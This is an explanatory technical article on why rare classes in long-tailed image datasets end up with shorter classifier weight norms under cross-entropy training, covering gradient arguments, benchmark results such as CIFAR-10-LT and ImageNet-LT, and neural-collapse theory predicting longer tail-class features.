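# Why rare classes get smaller norms under cross-entropy training, and whether this explains long-tailed errors

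## What are class weights, features and logits, and what is a long-tailed error?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a species or a card payment to "fraudulent" or "legitimate". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Often a few classes have most of the examples, while many others have only a handful each. A network trained on such data usually recognises the common classes well and the rare ones badly. One popular explanation is that certain vectors inside the network are shorter for rare classes. Assessing this explanation requires some notation, partly because researchers have applied it to different vectors.

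### The last layer of a classifier

The classifiers in this literature have two parts. A deep network, the feature extractor, turns an input x into a list of numbers h, called its feature (or representation, or embedding). A single linear layer then scores the classes. It holds one weight vector w_k for each class k and usually one extra number b_k, the bias, and it computes

z_k = w_k·h + b_k

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The score z_k is the logit of class k, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, treat this as the common case for image recognition, and the design has outlived the networks of that period. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, use the same formula on top of CLIP, a large model pretrained on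 images and text.

The norm of a vector, written ‖v‖, is its ordinary Euclidean length. Since a dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, the logit can also take this form:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k + b_k

Here θ_k is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of class k. The class gets a high logit when the two vectors point in similar directions, and their lengths scale that logit up or down. Of the two lengths, only ‖w_k‖ differs between classes, because the same feature h goes into every class's logit. Kim and Kim (2019), in *Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning*, therefore describe ‖w_k‖ as a multiplicative bias, which can favor or disadvantage a class on every input. They leave out the additive bias b_k for brevity. Kang and colleagues also drop it when they rescale the weights, saying that it barely affects the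 logits or the predictions.

### Softmax and cross-entropy

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss for one example is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero.

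Take an invented case with three classes, no biases and a feature of length 5.

| Class | ‖w_k‖ | cos θ_k | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (common) | 1.0 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.665 |
| B (in between) | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.090 |
| C (rare) | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.245 |

The network predicts A. The loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41, if A is correct, and about 1.41 if C is correct. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. If C is correct, the margin is 2 − 3 = −1, and a negative margin always means the prediction is wrong.

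The classifier does not predict C here, even though the feature points closer to C's direction than to A's. If C's weight vector were as long as A's, C's logit would be 4 and the classifier would predict C. This example illustrates the norm explanation, but because its numbers are invented, it shows only that such an error is possible.

By contrast, when there are no biases, lengthening a feature changes the loss and the network's confidence about that input, but never the predicted class. For example, doubling ‖h‖ to 10 turns the logits into 6, 2 and 4, which raises A's probability from 0.665 to 0.867 but doesn't change the ranking. Feature lengths can still matter indirectly, since they affect how the weights develop during training.

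Training adjusts the extractor and the linear layer together to reduce the average loss over all examples. Kim and Kim rewrite that average as a sum over classes, in which the mean loss of class j is multiplied by n_j/N, the class's share of the training examples. A class with a hundred times as many images as another therefore counts a hundred times as much. The argument that rare classes end up with short weight vectors starts from this imbalance.

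### Long-tailed data

The phrase "long tail" comes from business writing. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) traces its popularity to Chris Anderson's book *The Long Tail*, which describes how a vast number of niche products can together sell as much as a few bestsellers. In machine learning, the review uses the term for imbalanced data with very many rare classes that together matter a great deal, but it notes that researchers now often treat "long-tailed" and "imbalanced" as synonyms. The common classes are called the head and the rare ones the tail.

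Such data occur naturally. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) point out in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* that some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others. Fraud detection and network security have the same problem, and there the rare class is the one people most want to catch.

The usual measure of class imbalance is the imbalance ratio R, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. R doesn't depend on the sizes of the classes in between, so two datasets with the same R can have quite different tails.

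Much of the evidence about norms comes from four image datasets. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) made long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two balanced collections of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. It cut the training images of each successive class along an exponential curve and left the test set unchanged. Experimenters choose the curve, so they can vary R from 1 to 200 with the same pictures and the same network. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) made a larger dataset, ImageNet-LT, by sampling from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with class sizes set by a Pareto distribution. The 2018 edition of iNaturalist contains volunteers' photographs of plants and animals, and was already imbalanced when collected.

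| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class | R | Evaluation images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 12,406 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 50 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 3 |

The CIFAR rows show the common setting R = 100. For iNaturalist, researchers usually report results on the validation set, which has 24,426 images according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, or three per species. That is too few to measure accuracy reliably for a single species, so researchers pool the classes into groups. Liu and colleagues set the customary cut-offs: many-shot classes have more than 100 training images, medium-shot classes 20 to 100, and few-shot classes fewer than 20. By these cut-offs, CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100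 has no few-shot classes, so a method that works there may still fail on ImageNet-LT. The benchmarks remain in use. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-100-LT, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018, with a similar split into head, medium and tail classes.

### Why the tests are balanced

All four datasets pair an imbalanced training set with a balanced evaluation set. *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) explains that, for ImageNet-LT, this gives head and tail classes the same influence on the measured accuracy. On an imbalanced test set, a network could misclassify almost every tail example and still score well. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (De Alvis and Seneviratne, 2024) therefore recommends balanced accuracy, the unweighted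 average of the per-class accuracies. On a balanced test set, this equals ordinary accuracy.

Cross-entropy training pushes a network to estimate how probable each class is given the image, under the class frequencies in the training set. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the likelihood of the image under the class times the frequency of the class. If an image fits a common class and a rare class equally well, guessing the common one is therefore right on data that resemble the training set. On a balanced test, there is no reason to prefer the common class. De Alvis and Seneviratne show that a classifier minimises balanced error by choosing the class under which the image is most likely, ignoring class frequencies. So even a network that had learned its training distribution perfectly would make some tail errors simply because the class frequencies in the test differ from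 those in training.

### What the errors look like

In *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Li, Cheung and Jiang (2023) trained a ResNet-32, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10-LT with plain cross-entropy at R = 100. The table lists the network's accuracy on each class next to the class size given by the exponential curve.

| Class index | Training images | Test accuracy (%) |
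|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 2,997 | 98.2 |
| 2 | 1,796 | 83.2 |
| 3 | 1,077 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 645 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 387 | 65.1 |
| 6 | 232 | 68.8 |
| 7 | 139 | 59.5 |
| 8 | 83 | 49.0 |
| 9 | 50 | 44.6 |

The average accuracy across the ten classes is 71.07%. The test set has 1,000 images per class, and the three classes with the fewest training images account for 1,469 of the 2,893 errors, while the three with the most account for only 276. If the test set had the same class proportions as the training set, the same ten accuracies would average about 87%, and the low accuracy on rare classes would be hard to see in the average.

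The decline is steep but uneven. Class 1 has higher accuracy than class 0 with three-fifths as many images, and classes 4 and 6 each have higher accuracy than the larger class just before them. Some classes are easier than others whatever their size, so poor accuracy on a single rare class is weak evidence that rarity is the cause. On CIFAR-100-LT at the same imbalance ratio, Li and colleagues report 89% accuracy for the largest class and 2% for the smallest. The imbalance ratio R also doesn't predict overall difficulty across datasets. Their cross-entropy baseline reaches 63.8% on iNaturalist 2018 but only 44.5% on ImageNet-LT, where R is about half as large.

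In Kim and Kim's table of true against predicted classes for CIFAR-10-LT, the network often assigns images from rare classes to common ones. Here, a "long-tailed error" is an input from a tail class that the network misclassifies, typically as a larger class. De Alvis and Seneviratne plot margins for a cross-entropy network on CIFAR-100 at R = 100, where most margins for the most frequent class are above zero but many for the least frequent class are below it.

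Better features alone do not close the gap. When Shi and colleagues froze CLIP and trained only a linear classifier on top, overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose, but mainly because the head classes improved, while the tail classes gained little.

Cui and colleagues report a cross-entropy error rate of 6.6% on the full, balanced CIFAR-10 and 29.6% on the long-tailed version at R = 100. The long-tailed version also has only a quarter of the training images, and its smallest class has 50 instead of 5,000. Fifty images might be too few to learn the class properly even if every other class also had fifty. The increase in error therefore combines the effect of class imbalance with the effect of having little data, and the norm explanation applies mainly to the first.

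### Three norms and one explanation

Papers on this subject use the word "norm" for three quantities.

Each class k has one weight norm, ‖w_k‖, which you can compute from the trained linear layer without running the network on any images. In the invented example, the weight norms were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5.

Each input has its own feature norm ‖h‖, which was 5 in the example. The feature norm of a rare class is an average over images of that class, so it depends on whether those images come from the training set or the test set.

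The logit norm is the length of the whole vector of logits for one input. For the logits 3, 1 and 2, it is about 3.7. It is the hardest of the three norms to interpret because it can change while the softmax probabilities stay the same. Subtracting 2 from every logit in the example gives 1, −1 and 0, which lowers the norm to about 1.4 but leaves every probability unchanged. Terminology also varies. Some work on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using information from their neighbours, calls the logit vector the node representation, so "representation norms" there may refer to logits and not features. In discussions of images, "smaller logits" usually means a smaller logit for the correct class, not a smaller logit norm.

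These quantities need not change together. Li and colleagues, for example, argue that tail classes get short weight vectors, which keep those classes' logits low, and propose longer tail features to compensate.

The common explanation is that a class with few examples gets short vectors, which shift the decision boundary towards that class, so inputs that belong to it fall on the wrong side. Kim and Kim state a version of this for weight vectors and call the relationship causal.

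Each link needs its own evidence. The first requires measuring the vectors after training. Kang and colleagues and Kim and Kim both found that weight norms track class size in image classifiers, but this doesn't show that feature norms do too. The second link depends on angles and biases as well as norms. The third is the hardest to establish, because rare classes differ from common ones in more than their norms. Kim and Kim found that test images of rare classes produce features far from those of the training images, a failure of generalisation that could cause errors wherever the decision boundary lay. Rare classes could therefore have both small weight norms and low accuracy even if the small norms caused few of the errors. Testing this requires changing the norms while holding the features fixed, then counting how many errors disappear.

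## Why do rare classes get shorter weight vectors?

Training changes every class's weight vector slightly with each batch of examples, and any difference in length must build up from these changes. The changes depend on the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

### Attraction and repulsion

For one example with feature h and correct class y, the cross-entropy loss −log p_y can be written as

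L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k equals 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Since z_k = w_k·h + b_k, the derivative with respect to the weight vector is the same number times h. Summed over all training examples i, this gives

∂L/∂w_k = Σ_i (p_k,i − y_k,i) h_i

Gradient descent moves w_k the opposite way. With learning rate η, one step is

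w_k ← w_k + η [ Σ_(i in class k) (1 − p_k,i) h_i − Σ_(i not in class k) p_k,i h_i ]

Examples of class k move w_k towards their features (attraction), and all other examples move it away from theirs (repulsion). An example that the network already classifies confidently and correctly contributes almost nothing to either.

In *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2022) rewrite each part as a class size times a weighted average feature. For a class with 50 examples, the attraction then has a coefficient of 50, while the repulsion from a class with 5,000 examples has a coefficient of 5,000. They conclude that repulsion dominates for rare classes and pushes their vectors away from the features of common classes. Since the same features repel every rare class, the rare vectors end up pointing in similar directions and may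 even merge, which is called minority collapse. This argument is about the vectors' direction and doesn't establish how long they become.

### One hundred examples against one

Suppose class A has 100 examples, all with the feature (1, 0), and class B has a single example with the feature (0.6, 0.8). The classifier has no biases, the features stay fixed, both weight vectors start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the loss is the average over the 101 examples.

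At the start, the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. B's example therefore pulls w_B toward its feature with a strength of 0.5/101, or about 0.005, while A's examples together push w_B away from theirs with a strength of 50/101, or about 0.495. After one step, w_B is (−0.492, 0.004), which points almost exactly opposite to A's feature.

| Steps | w_A | w_B | Length of each | Probability of A on A's examples | Probability of B on B's example |
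|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.492, −0.004) | (−0.492, 0.004) | 0.492 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 2 | (0.758, −0.009) | (−0.758, 0.009) | 0.758 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (0.932, −0.015) | (−0.932, 0.015) | 0.932 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The network misclassifies B's example after the first step and becomes more confident in the mistake with the next two. (Much longer training would correct it, because A's examples contribute less as the network fits them.) The two weight vectors have the same length throughout, so here an imbalance of 100 to 1 produces an error on the rare class without any difference in norm. The lengths stay equal because the probabilities sum to one, which makes the changes from each example sum to zero across the weight vectors. With two classes that start at zero, each vector is therefore always the negative of the other.

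The lengths differ if we add a third class, C, with 100 examples. Suppose the features of A, B and C are at right angles to one another and each have length 1. After one step, w_A and w_C have length 0.37 and w_B has length 0.23. After three steps, the lengths are 0.92 and 0.58. Each common class's vector is pulled strongly toward its own 100 examples, while w_B is only pushed, more weakly, away from the features of A and C. With nine common classes and one rare one, the rare vector is about a third as long as the others after the first step.

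Even in this simple case, which vector is longer depends on the angles between features as well as on class sizes. If the features of A and C have a cosine of 0.8 instead of 0, the two repulsions on w_B point in similar directions and add up, while the attraction and repulsion on w_A partly cancel. After one step, the rare class's vector is then longer, at 0.31 against 0.22. For two or more equally common classes whose features are all the same angle apart, the rare class's vector becomes the longer one once the cosine exceeds 0.5.

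### When does an example lengthen a vector?

Kim and Kim address length directly. They write the logit as ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k and differentiate the loss ℓ of one example with respect to the norm:

∂ℓ/∂‖w_k‖ = (p_k − y_k) ‖h‖ cos θ_k

Training lengthens w_k when this is negative. For an example of class k, p_k − 1 is negative, so it lengthens w_k if cos θ_k is positive, which means the feature lies within 90 degrees of w_k. For an example of any other class, p_k is positive, so it lengthens w_k only if cos θ_k is negative.

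Once a network fits its training data reasonably well, the features of a class usually lie within 90 degrees of its weight vector, so the class's own examples lengthen that vector. Examples of other classes can lengthen or shorten it, depending on how the classes are related. Each class also counts in the loss in proportion to its size, so Kim and Kim infer that the most frequent class is likely to have the longest vector. That is a reasonable expectation for the largest class, but their argument doesn't derive the full ranking of classes by vector length.

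Other papers use a looser argument. Li and colleagues, who proposed the feature-balanced loss, note that non-target classes get a positive gradient on their logits, which they call punishment. They write that tail-class weights "always receive punishment signals" and that their norm is therefore "always reduced". Taken literally, the premise is wrong, because a tail class's own examples attract its vector. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise, because repulsion lowers a logit by shortening a vector that points towards the feature but by lengthening one that points away.

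The example with 100 against 1 is a case of the latter. After the first step, A's features are almost 180 degrees from w_B, so A's examples lengthen w_B. Only B's own example shortens it, because the cosine between w_B and B's feature is −0.59.

Softmax training updates every class's weight vector on every example. In the two-class case above, both vectors receive gradients of exactly the same size despite the 100-to-1 imbalance. This conflicts with another explanation for the shorter vectors, from Zhang, Li and Zhu (2026). In *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?*, they argue that a class's weights get updated about as often as the class appears, so the total gradient those weights receive is roughly proportional to class size, and their norm scales accordingly.

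### Attraction and repulsion change during training

A version of the frequency argument that accounts for changes in p_k holds up better. For CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, the table shows the coefficients of attraction, 1 − p_k, and of repulsion, p_k, each summed over the whole training set. It compares a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 with one that gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set.

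| Class size | Attraction, equal probabilities | Repulsion, equal probabilities | Attraction, probabilities equal to frequencies | Repulsion, probabilities equal to frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 741 | 2,985 | 2,985 |
| 645 | 581 | 1,176 | 611 | 611 |
| 50 | 45 | 1,236 | 50 | 50 |

At the start of training, repulsion on the rarest class outweighs attraction by 27 to 1, which is the imbalance Xie and colleagues describe. However, a network can remove most of this imbalance by learning to predict rare classes rarely, and it can do so by adjusting only the biases. Attraction and repulsion then have the same total weight for each class, n_k(1 − n_k/N), where class k has n_k of the N training examples.

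The update to w_k is now that number times the difference between the class's mean feature and the mean feature of all other examples, so each weight vector moves towards what distinguishes its class from the rest. If these differences are about the same size for all classes, the vector of the largest class moves 60 times as fast as that of the smallest. This explains the slow growth of rare-class vectors without assuming that anything shrinks them.

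The norms won't necessarily end up 60 times apart. The network fits examples of common classes sooner, and they then contribute little to the gradient, while rare examples that are still poorly fitted keep contributing. The calculation also treats features as fixed, but in a real network they change along with the weights.

Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10-LT and measured the gradient on the rarest class's weight vector from the 40th pass through the training data onwards. Under cross-entropy, the other classes' contributions to this gradient differed enormously in size. Their remedy, ARB-Loss, multiplies each exp(z_k) in the softmax denominator by n_k/n_y, where y is the correct class. For an image from a class of 5,000, ARB-Loss therefore multiplies the term for a class of 50 by 1/100, so the image pushes the rarer class's vector away less strongly. The contributions became similar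 in size, and accuracy at R = 100 was 83.3%, compared with 70.4% for a plain model.

Balancing the gradients clearly helped. But ARB-Loss changes the directions of the weight vectors as well as their lengths, and it changes how the features develop, so the 13 points don't measure the effect of the norms alone. The paper's theoretical results allow a large imbalance between attraction and repulsion but don't prove that one occurs. They only put upper limits on the ratios between the largest possible attraction and repulsion, and those limits scale with class size.

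### How the norms develop

Kim and Kim tracked the weight norms of a ResNet-32 through 180 epochs on long-tailed CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy without regularisation. All the norms grew, including that of the rarest class, so training does not always reduce them. The norms showed no clear relation to class frequency early on, but later they separated in order of class size.

They attribute the late ordering to the network's poor performance early on, even on the training data. Overlapping features may be another reason. The feature extractor ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two features can be more than 90 degrees apart. Before the network has learned to separate the classes, their features could easily be similar enough for repulsion to lengthen rare-class vectors, as in the three-class example with a cosine of 0.8. The random starting weights would also obscure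 any early pattern. None of these studies tested these explanations against each other.

*Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (Alshammari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100-LT. All weight vectors grew during training, but those of common classes grew much faster. Norms were also uneven among the hidden-layer filters, which do not belong to particular classes.

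The final gap depends on the degree of imbalance. When Kim and Kim trained on balanced data, the norms were fairly uniform. In every imbalanced version, the most frequent class had the largest norm and the least frequent class the smallest, and the gap widened as R increased. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (Liu and Liu, 2021) measures the spread as the variance of the weight norms after cross-entropy training.

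| Dataset | R = 100 | R = 50 | R = 20 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 50.3 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 47.7 | 37.0 | 28.3 | 22.9 |

A variance measures spread and not order, but their plots of the norms on CIFAR-10-LT show the larger classes with the larger norms.

Every class in long-tailed CIFAR-10 has a different size, so we can't tell from those results how much norms vary between classes of equal size. Kim and Kim tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using a step imbalance in which half of the classes kept all 500 training images and the other half kept only 50, or 5 in a more extreme version. They then compared the norms of 20 randomly chosen classes from each half. Norms varied among classes of the same size, but only slightly compared with the difference between the frequent and infrequent groups. The pattern therefore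 also appears outside CIFAR and without an exponential class-size curve, and ordinary variation between classes is too small to explain it.

### Changing the sampling, keeping the features

Kang and colleagues found the same correlation on a larger scale, in a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet-LT. In a second training stage, they froze the feature extractor, gave the linear layer new random weights, and trained only that layer for ten more epochs with class-balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often. The resulting norms were almost equal, and those of the few-shot classes were slightly larger than the rest.

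The features were identical before and after, so they cannot by themselves have forced the rare classes to have short vectors. How often the classifier sees each class during training matters a great deal. (The retrained layer also had a new starting point and a shorter training run, but neither change favours rare classes in any obvious way.)

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT at R = 100, then retrained the classifier starting with the order of the norms reversed, so that rare classes had the longer vectors. Under plain cross-entropy, the order quickly flipped back, so the usual ordering doesn't depend on where the norms start.

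Balanced sampling doesn't always remove the gap. Kim and Kim repeated the images of rare classes in long-tailed CIFAR-10 until all classes appeared equally often, then trained the whole network on the result. The gap shrank considerably, but norms still increased with the original class size. In this experiment the extractor was also learning, and it could fit 50 repeated images more easily than 5,000 different ones. Attraction fades once the network has fitted a class's examples, so a lack of variety could keep a vector short even when classes appear equally often. This interpretation fits both experiments, but neither was designed to test it.

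Liu and Liu's results also show that more equal norms don't always go with higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, re-sampling cut the variance of the norms from 50.3 to 12.8, but accuracy fell from 71.3% to 70.0%. Deferred re-weighting, which gives rare classes extra weight in the loss only after a period of normal training, left the variance at 50.2 and raised accuracy to 75.4%.

### Object detection

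Many object detectors classify the objects they find with the same kind of linear layer and softmax. In *Overcoming Classifier Imbalance for Long-tail Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on two datasets. COCO has 80 object classes, most of them with between 1,000 and 10,000 labelled objects, and the weight norms of those classes all fell between about 0.75 and 1.25. On LVIS, which has 1,230 classes and a long tail, the norms rose with the number of training objects and were close to zero for the rarest classes.

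COCO and LVIS differ in the number of classes as well as in balance, and the three-class example suggests that a larger number of common classes can widen the gap by itself. Comparing the two datasets can't separate these effects. The ordering of norms within LVIS is stronger evidence, because all those classes belong to the same network.

*Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (Gaba, 2025) found the same ordering in Faster R-CNN trained on a later version of LVIS with 1,203 classes. The weight norms were highly skewed and correlated with the number of training objects per class. Gaba attributes the skew to negative gradients from common classes, which is essentially the punishment argument.

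Gaba also ran an experiment relevant to repulsion, though it measured accuracy and not norms. Balanced group softmax, the method from the 2020 detection paper, groups classes of similar frequency and applies a separate softmax within each group, which largely shields rare classes from repulsion by common ones. This method achieved an average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 15.6 on rare classes. When Gaba kept the number and sizes of the groups but assigned classes to them at random, so that rare and common classes competed again, the score fell to 2.6. Competition with common classes evidently lowers precision on rare classes a lot in this detector, whether it acts through the lengths of the weight vectors, their directions or both.

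## What does theory predict for the features of rare classes?

The gradient arguments for short weight vectors treat the features as fixed, so they cannot predict feature norms. The standard theory that covers both weight and feature norms is the unconstrained features model, which ignores everything in the network except the last layer. It predicts shorter weight vectors for rare classes, which matches the measurements, but under most conditions it predicts longer features for those classes.

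### From neural collapse to a simplified model

Theorists use the model to explain neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 after training networks on balanced data well past zero training error. Wang, Gao and Xie (2026) describe its four parts in *Space Alignment Matters*. All features of a class converge to the class mean. The class means, measured from their common average, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. Each weight vector lines up with its class mean. Finally, the network assigns every input to the class with the nearest mean.

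"As evenly as possible" means here that any two of the K centred class means have a cosine of −1/(K − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. With three classes the means are 120 degrees apart, and with ten they are about 96 degrees apart. With balanced data, all the weight vectors have the same length, and so do all the centred means.

The unconstrained features model treats the feature h_i of every training example as a free variable, which the optimiser can set to any vector. It minimises

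(1/N) Σ_i loss(W h_i, y_i) + (λ_W/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖²

where W holds the weight vectors and the loss is usually cross-entropy. The last two terms penalise long vectors. Without them, the loss could keep falling forever as the vectors grew. Weight decay, a standard setting in network training, corresponds to the λ_W term. The usual justification for free features is that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training examples.

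The model uses only the class sizes, not the images. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) shows that every local minimum is a global one if the features have more dimensions than there are classes. The remaining task is to describe the minimum when the class sizes differ.

### One weight vector, many features

A short calculation gives the main prediction. Take a class with n examples, ignore all other classes, and suppose that training has to reach a margin of w·h = m. The class has one weight vector w but n copies of the feature h, so with equal penalties the cost is

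½(‖w‖² + n‖h‖²)

The cheapest arrangement has w and h pointing the same way, so that ‖w‖‖h‖ = m. Replacing ‖h‖ by m/‖w‖ leaves a cost that depends only on ‖w‖, and it is lowest when the two terms are equal:

‖w‖² = m√n and ‖h‖² = m/√n

For example, let m = 1 and n = 100. If the weight vector and all hundred feature vectors have length 1, the penalty is 50.5. A weight vector of length 3.16 and feature vectors of length 0.316 reach the same margin with a penalty of 10. Lengthening the one weight vector that all the examples share adds less to the penalty than lengthening a hundred feature vectors. In a class with a single example, the weight vector isn't shared, so the penalty is lowest when both vectors have length 1.

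By this calculation, at R = 100 the head class's weight vector is 3.16 times as long as the tail class's, and the tail features are 3.16 times as long as the head features. The product of the two lengths is the same for both classes, so the logit is too. Li, Cheung and Jiang designed their feature-balanced loss to make longer features compensate for shorter weight vectors, but in the model this happens without a special loss.

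### The exact lengths when classes compete

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) solves the problem with all the classes present. It minimizes the total squared length of the weights and features while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. In the main case, half of the K classes are head classes, each with R times as many examples as each of the other classes.

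*Imbalance Trouble: Revisiting Neural-Collapse Geometry* proves that, at the optimum, the correct class's logit is 1 − 1/K and every other logit is −1/K, where K is the number of classes, whatever the imbalance. Every training example therefore has a margin of 1. The weights and features that produce these logits do depend on class size. The paper calls the resulting arrangement of weights and features simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI).

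The lengths come from a singular value decomposition of the table of logits, which splits the task into independent distinctions, each with a strength. If each tail class has one example, telling head classes from one another has strength √R, telling the head group from the tail group has strength s = √((R + 1)/2), and telling tail classes from one another has strength 1. A weight vector's squared length is a sum of these strengths, with a share of 1 − 2/K for distinctions within the class's own group and 1/K for head against tail. For features, the same shares are divided by the strengths instead of multiplied. The ratios are

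‖w_head‖² / ‖w_tail‖² = [(1 − 2/K)√R + s/K] / [(1 − 2/K) + s/K]

‖h_tail‖² / ‖h_head‖² = [(1 − 2/K) + 1/(Ks)] / [(1 − 2/K)/√R + 1/(Ks)]

For ten classes and R = 100, the strengths are 10, 7.11 and 1.

| | Head class | Tail class | Longer vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight length | 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 7.11 = 8.71 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.11 = 1.51 | Head, by a factor of 2.4 |
| Squared feature length | 0.8/10 + 0.1/7.11 = 0.094 | 0.8/1 + 0.1/7.11 = 0.814 | Tail, by a factor of 2.9 |

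As the number of classes grows, both factors approach 3.16, the value from the simple calculation. With two classes, both are exactly 1, which fits the equal weight norms in the earlier two-class example.

The directions change too. In the ten-class case, two tail weight vectors are about 70 degrees apart and two head weight vectors about 99 degrees. A head class's weight vector is within about 6 degrees of its feature, but a tail class's is about 36 degrees away. Wang and colleagues found that weights and class means also point in different directions in networks trained on long-tailed data, but the angle was about the same for head, medium and tail classes, so SELI doesn't describe this part of the geometry well.

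Misalignment might also cause errors by itself. Wang and colleagues analyse an idealised case with equal lengths, in which every weight vector is turned away from its class mean by the same angle α. The error rate falls exponentially as the noise in the features shrinks, and they show that misalignment multiplies the best possible exponent by at most cos²α. At 36 degrees, this upper limit is about 0.66.

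Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that with imbalanced data and more than two classes, no positive amount of regularisation produces SELI exactly. The solution only approaches it as the regularisation goes to zero. They also trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and the simpler datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The ratios of weight norms moved towards the predicted values, but the feature norms matched the predictions poorly at R = 100.

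### Cross-entropy with regularisation

Networks usually train with some weight decay, and a final ReLU often keeps their features non-negative. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, solve this version. The features of each class still collapse to their mean, and the class means are at right angles to one another, whatever the class sizes. Their squared length is

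‖h_k‖² = √((K − 1)λ_W / (Kλ_H)) · M_k/√n_k

Here M_k is the margin of class k. The 1/√n_k also appears in the simple calculation, but the margin now depends on class size too, because regularisation penalises large margins.

Balancing costs against benefits gives M_k. Since the class means are at right angles, each class can be treated separately. A margin of m for class k contributes

(n_k/N) log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) + m √(n_k λ_W λ_H (K − 1)/K)

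to the objective. The first term is the class's share of the cross-entropy loss, which falls as m grows. The second is the lowest penalty for which the vectors can reach that margin. The sum is smallest at

M_k = log(1 + K(√(n_k/C) − 1)), where C = N² λ_W λ_H K/(K − 1)

If class k has C or fewer training examples (n_k ≤ C), the best margin is zero, because any larger margin would increase the penalties by more than it reduced the loss.

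Above C, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the class size, while √n_k grows faster. The ratio M_k/√n_k is zero at C, rises to a peak and then falls. With ten classes, the peak is at about three times C. Dang and colleagues therefore point out that feature norms under cross-entropy do not always decrease with class size, unlike in the SELI solution.

The next table applies the formulas to ten classes, five of them tail classes, at R = 100.

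| Size of each tail class | Tail margin | Head margin | Tail feature length ÷ head feature length | Head weight length ÷ tail weight length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 C | 0.05 | 4.52 | 0.33 | 4.1 |
| 1.1 C | 0.40 | 4.56 | 0.93 | 3.8 |
| 2 C | 1.64 | 4.89 | 1.83 | 3.3 |
| 10 C | 3.12 | 5.73 | 2.33 | 3.0 |
| 100 C | 4.51 | 6.90 | 2.56 | 2.8 |

Tail features are shorter than head features only when the tail classes are within about 12% of the threshold. Everywhere else above the threshold they are longer, and they are at least twice as long when the tail classes are well above it. Head classes have longer weight vectors in every row.

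With regularisation, rare classes have smaller margins, whereas in SELI all margins are equal. The correct logit is (K − 1)/K times the margin, so rare classes also have smaller correct logits. A rare class can therefore have longer features but smaller correct logits, so the claims about feature length and logit size need separate tests.

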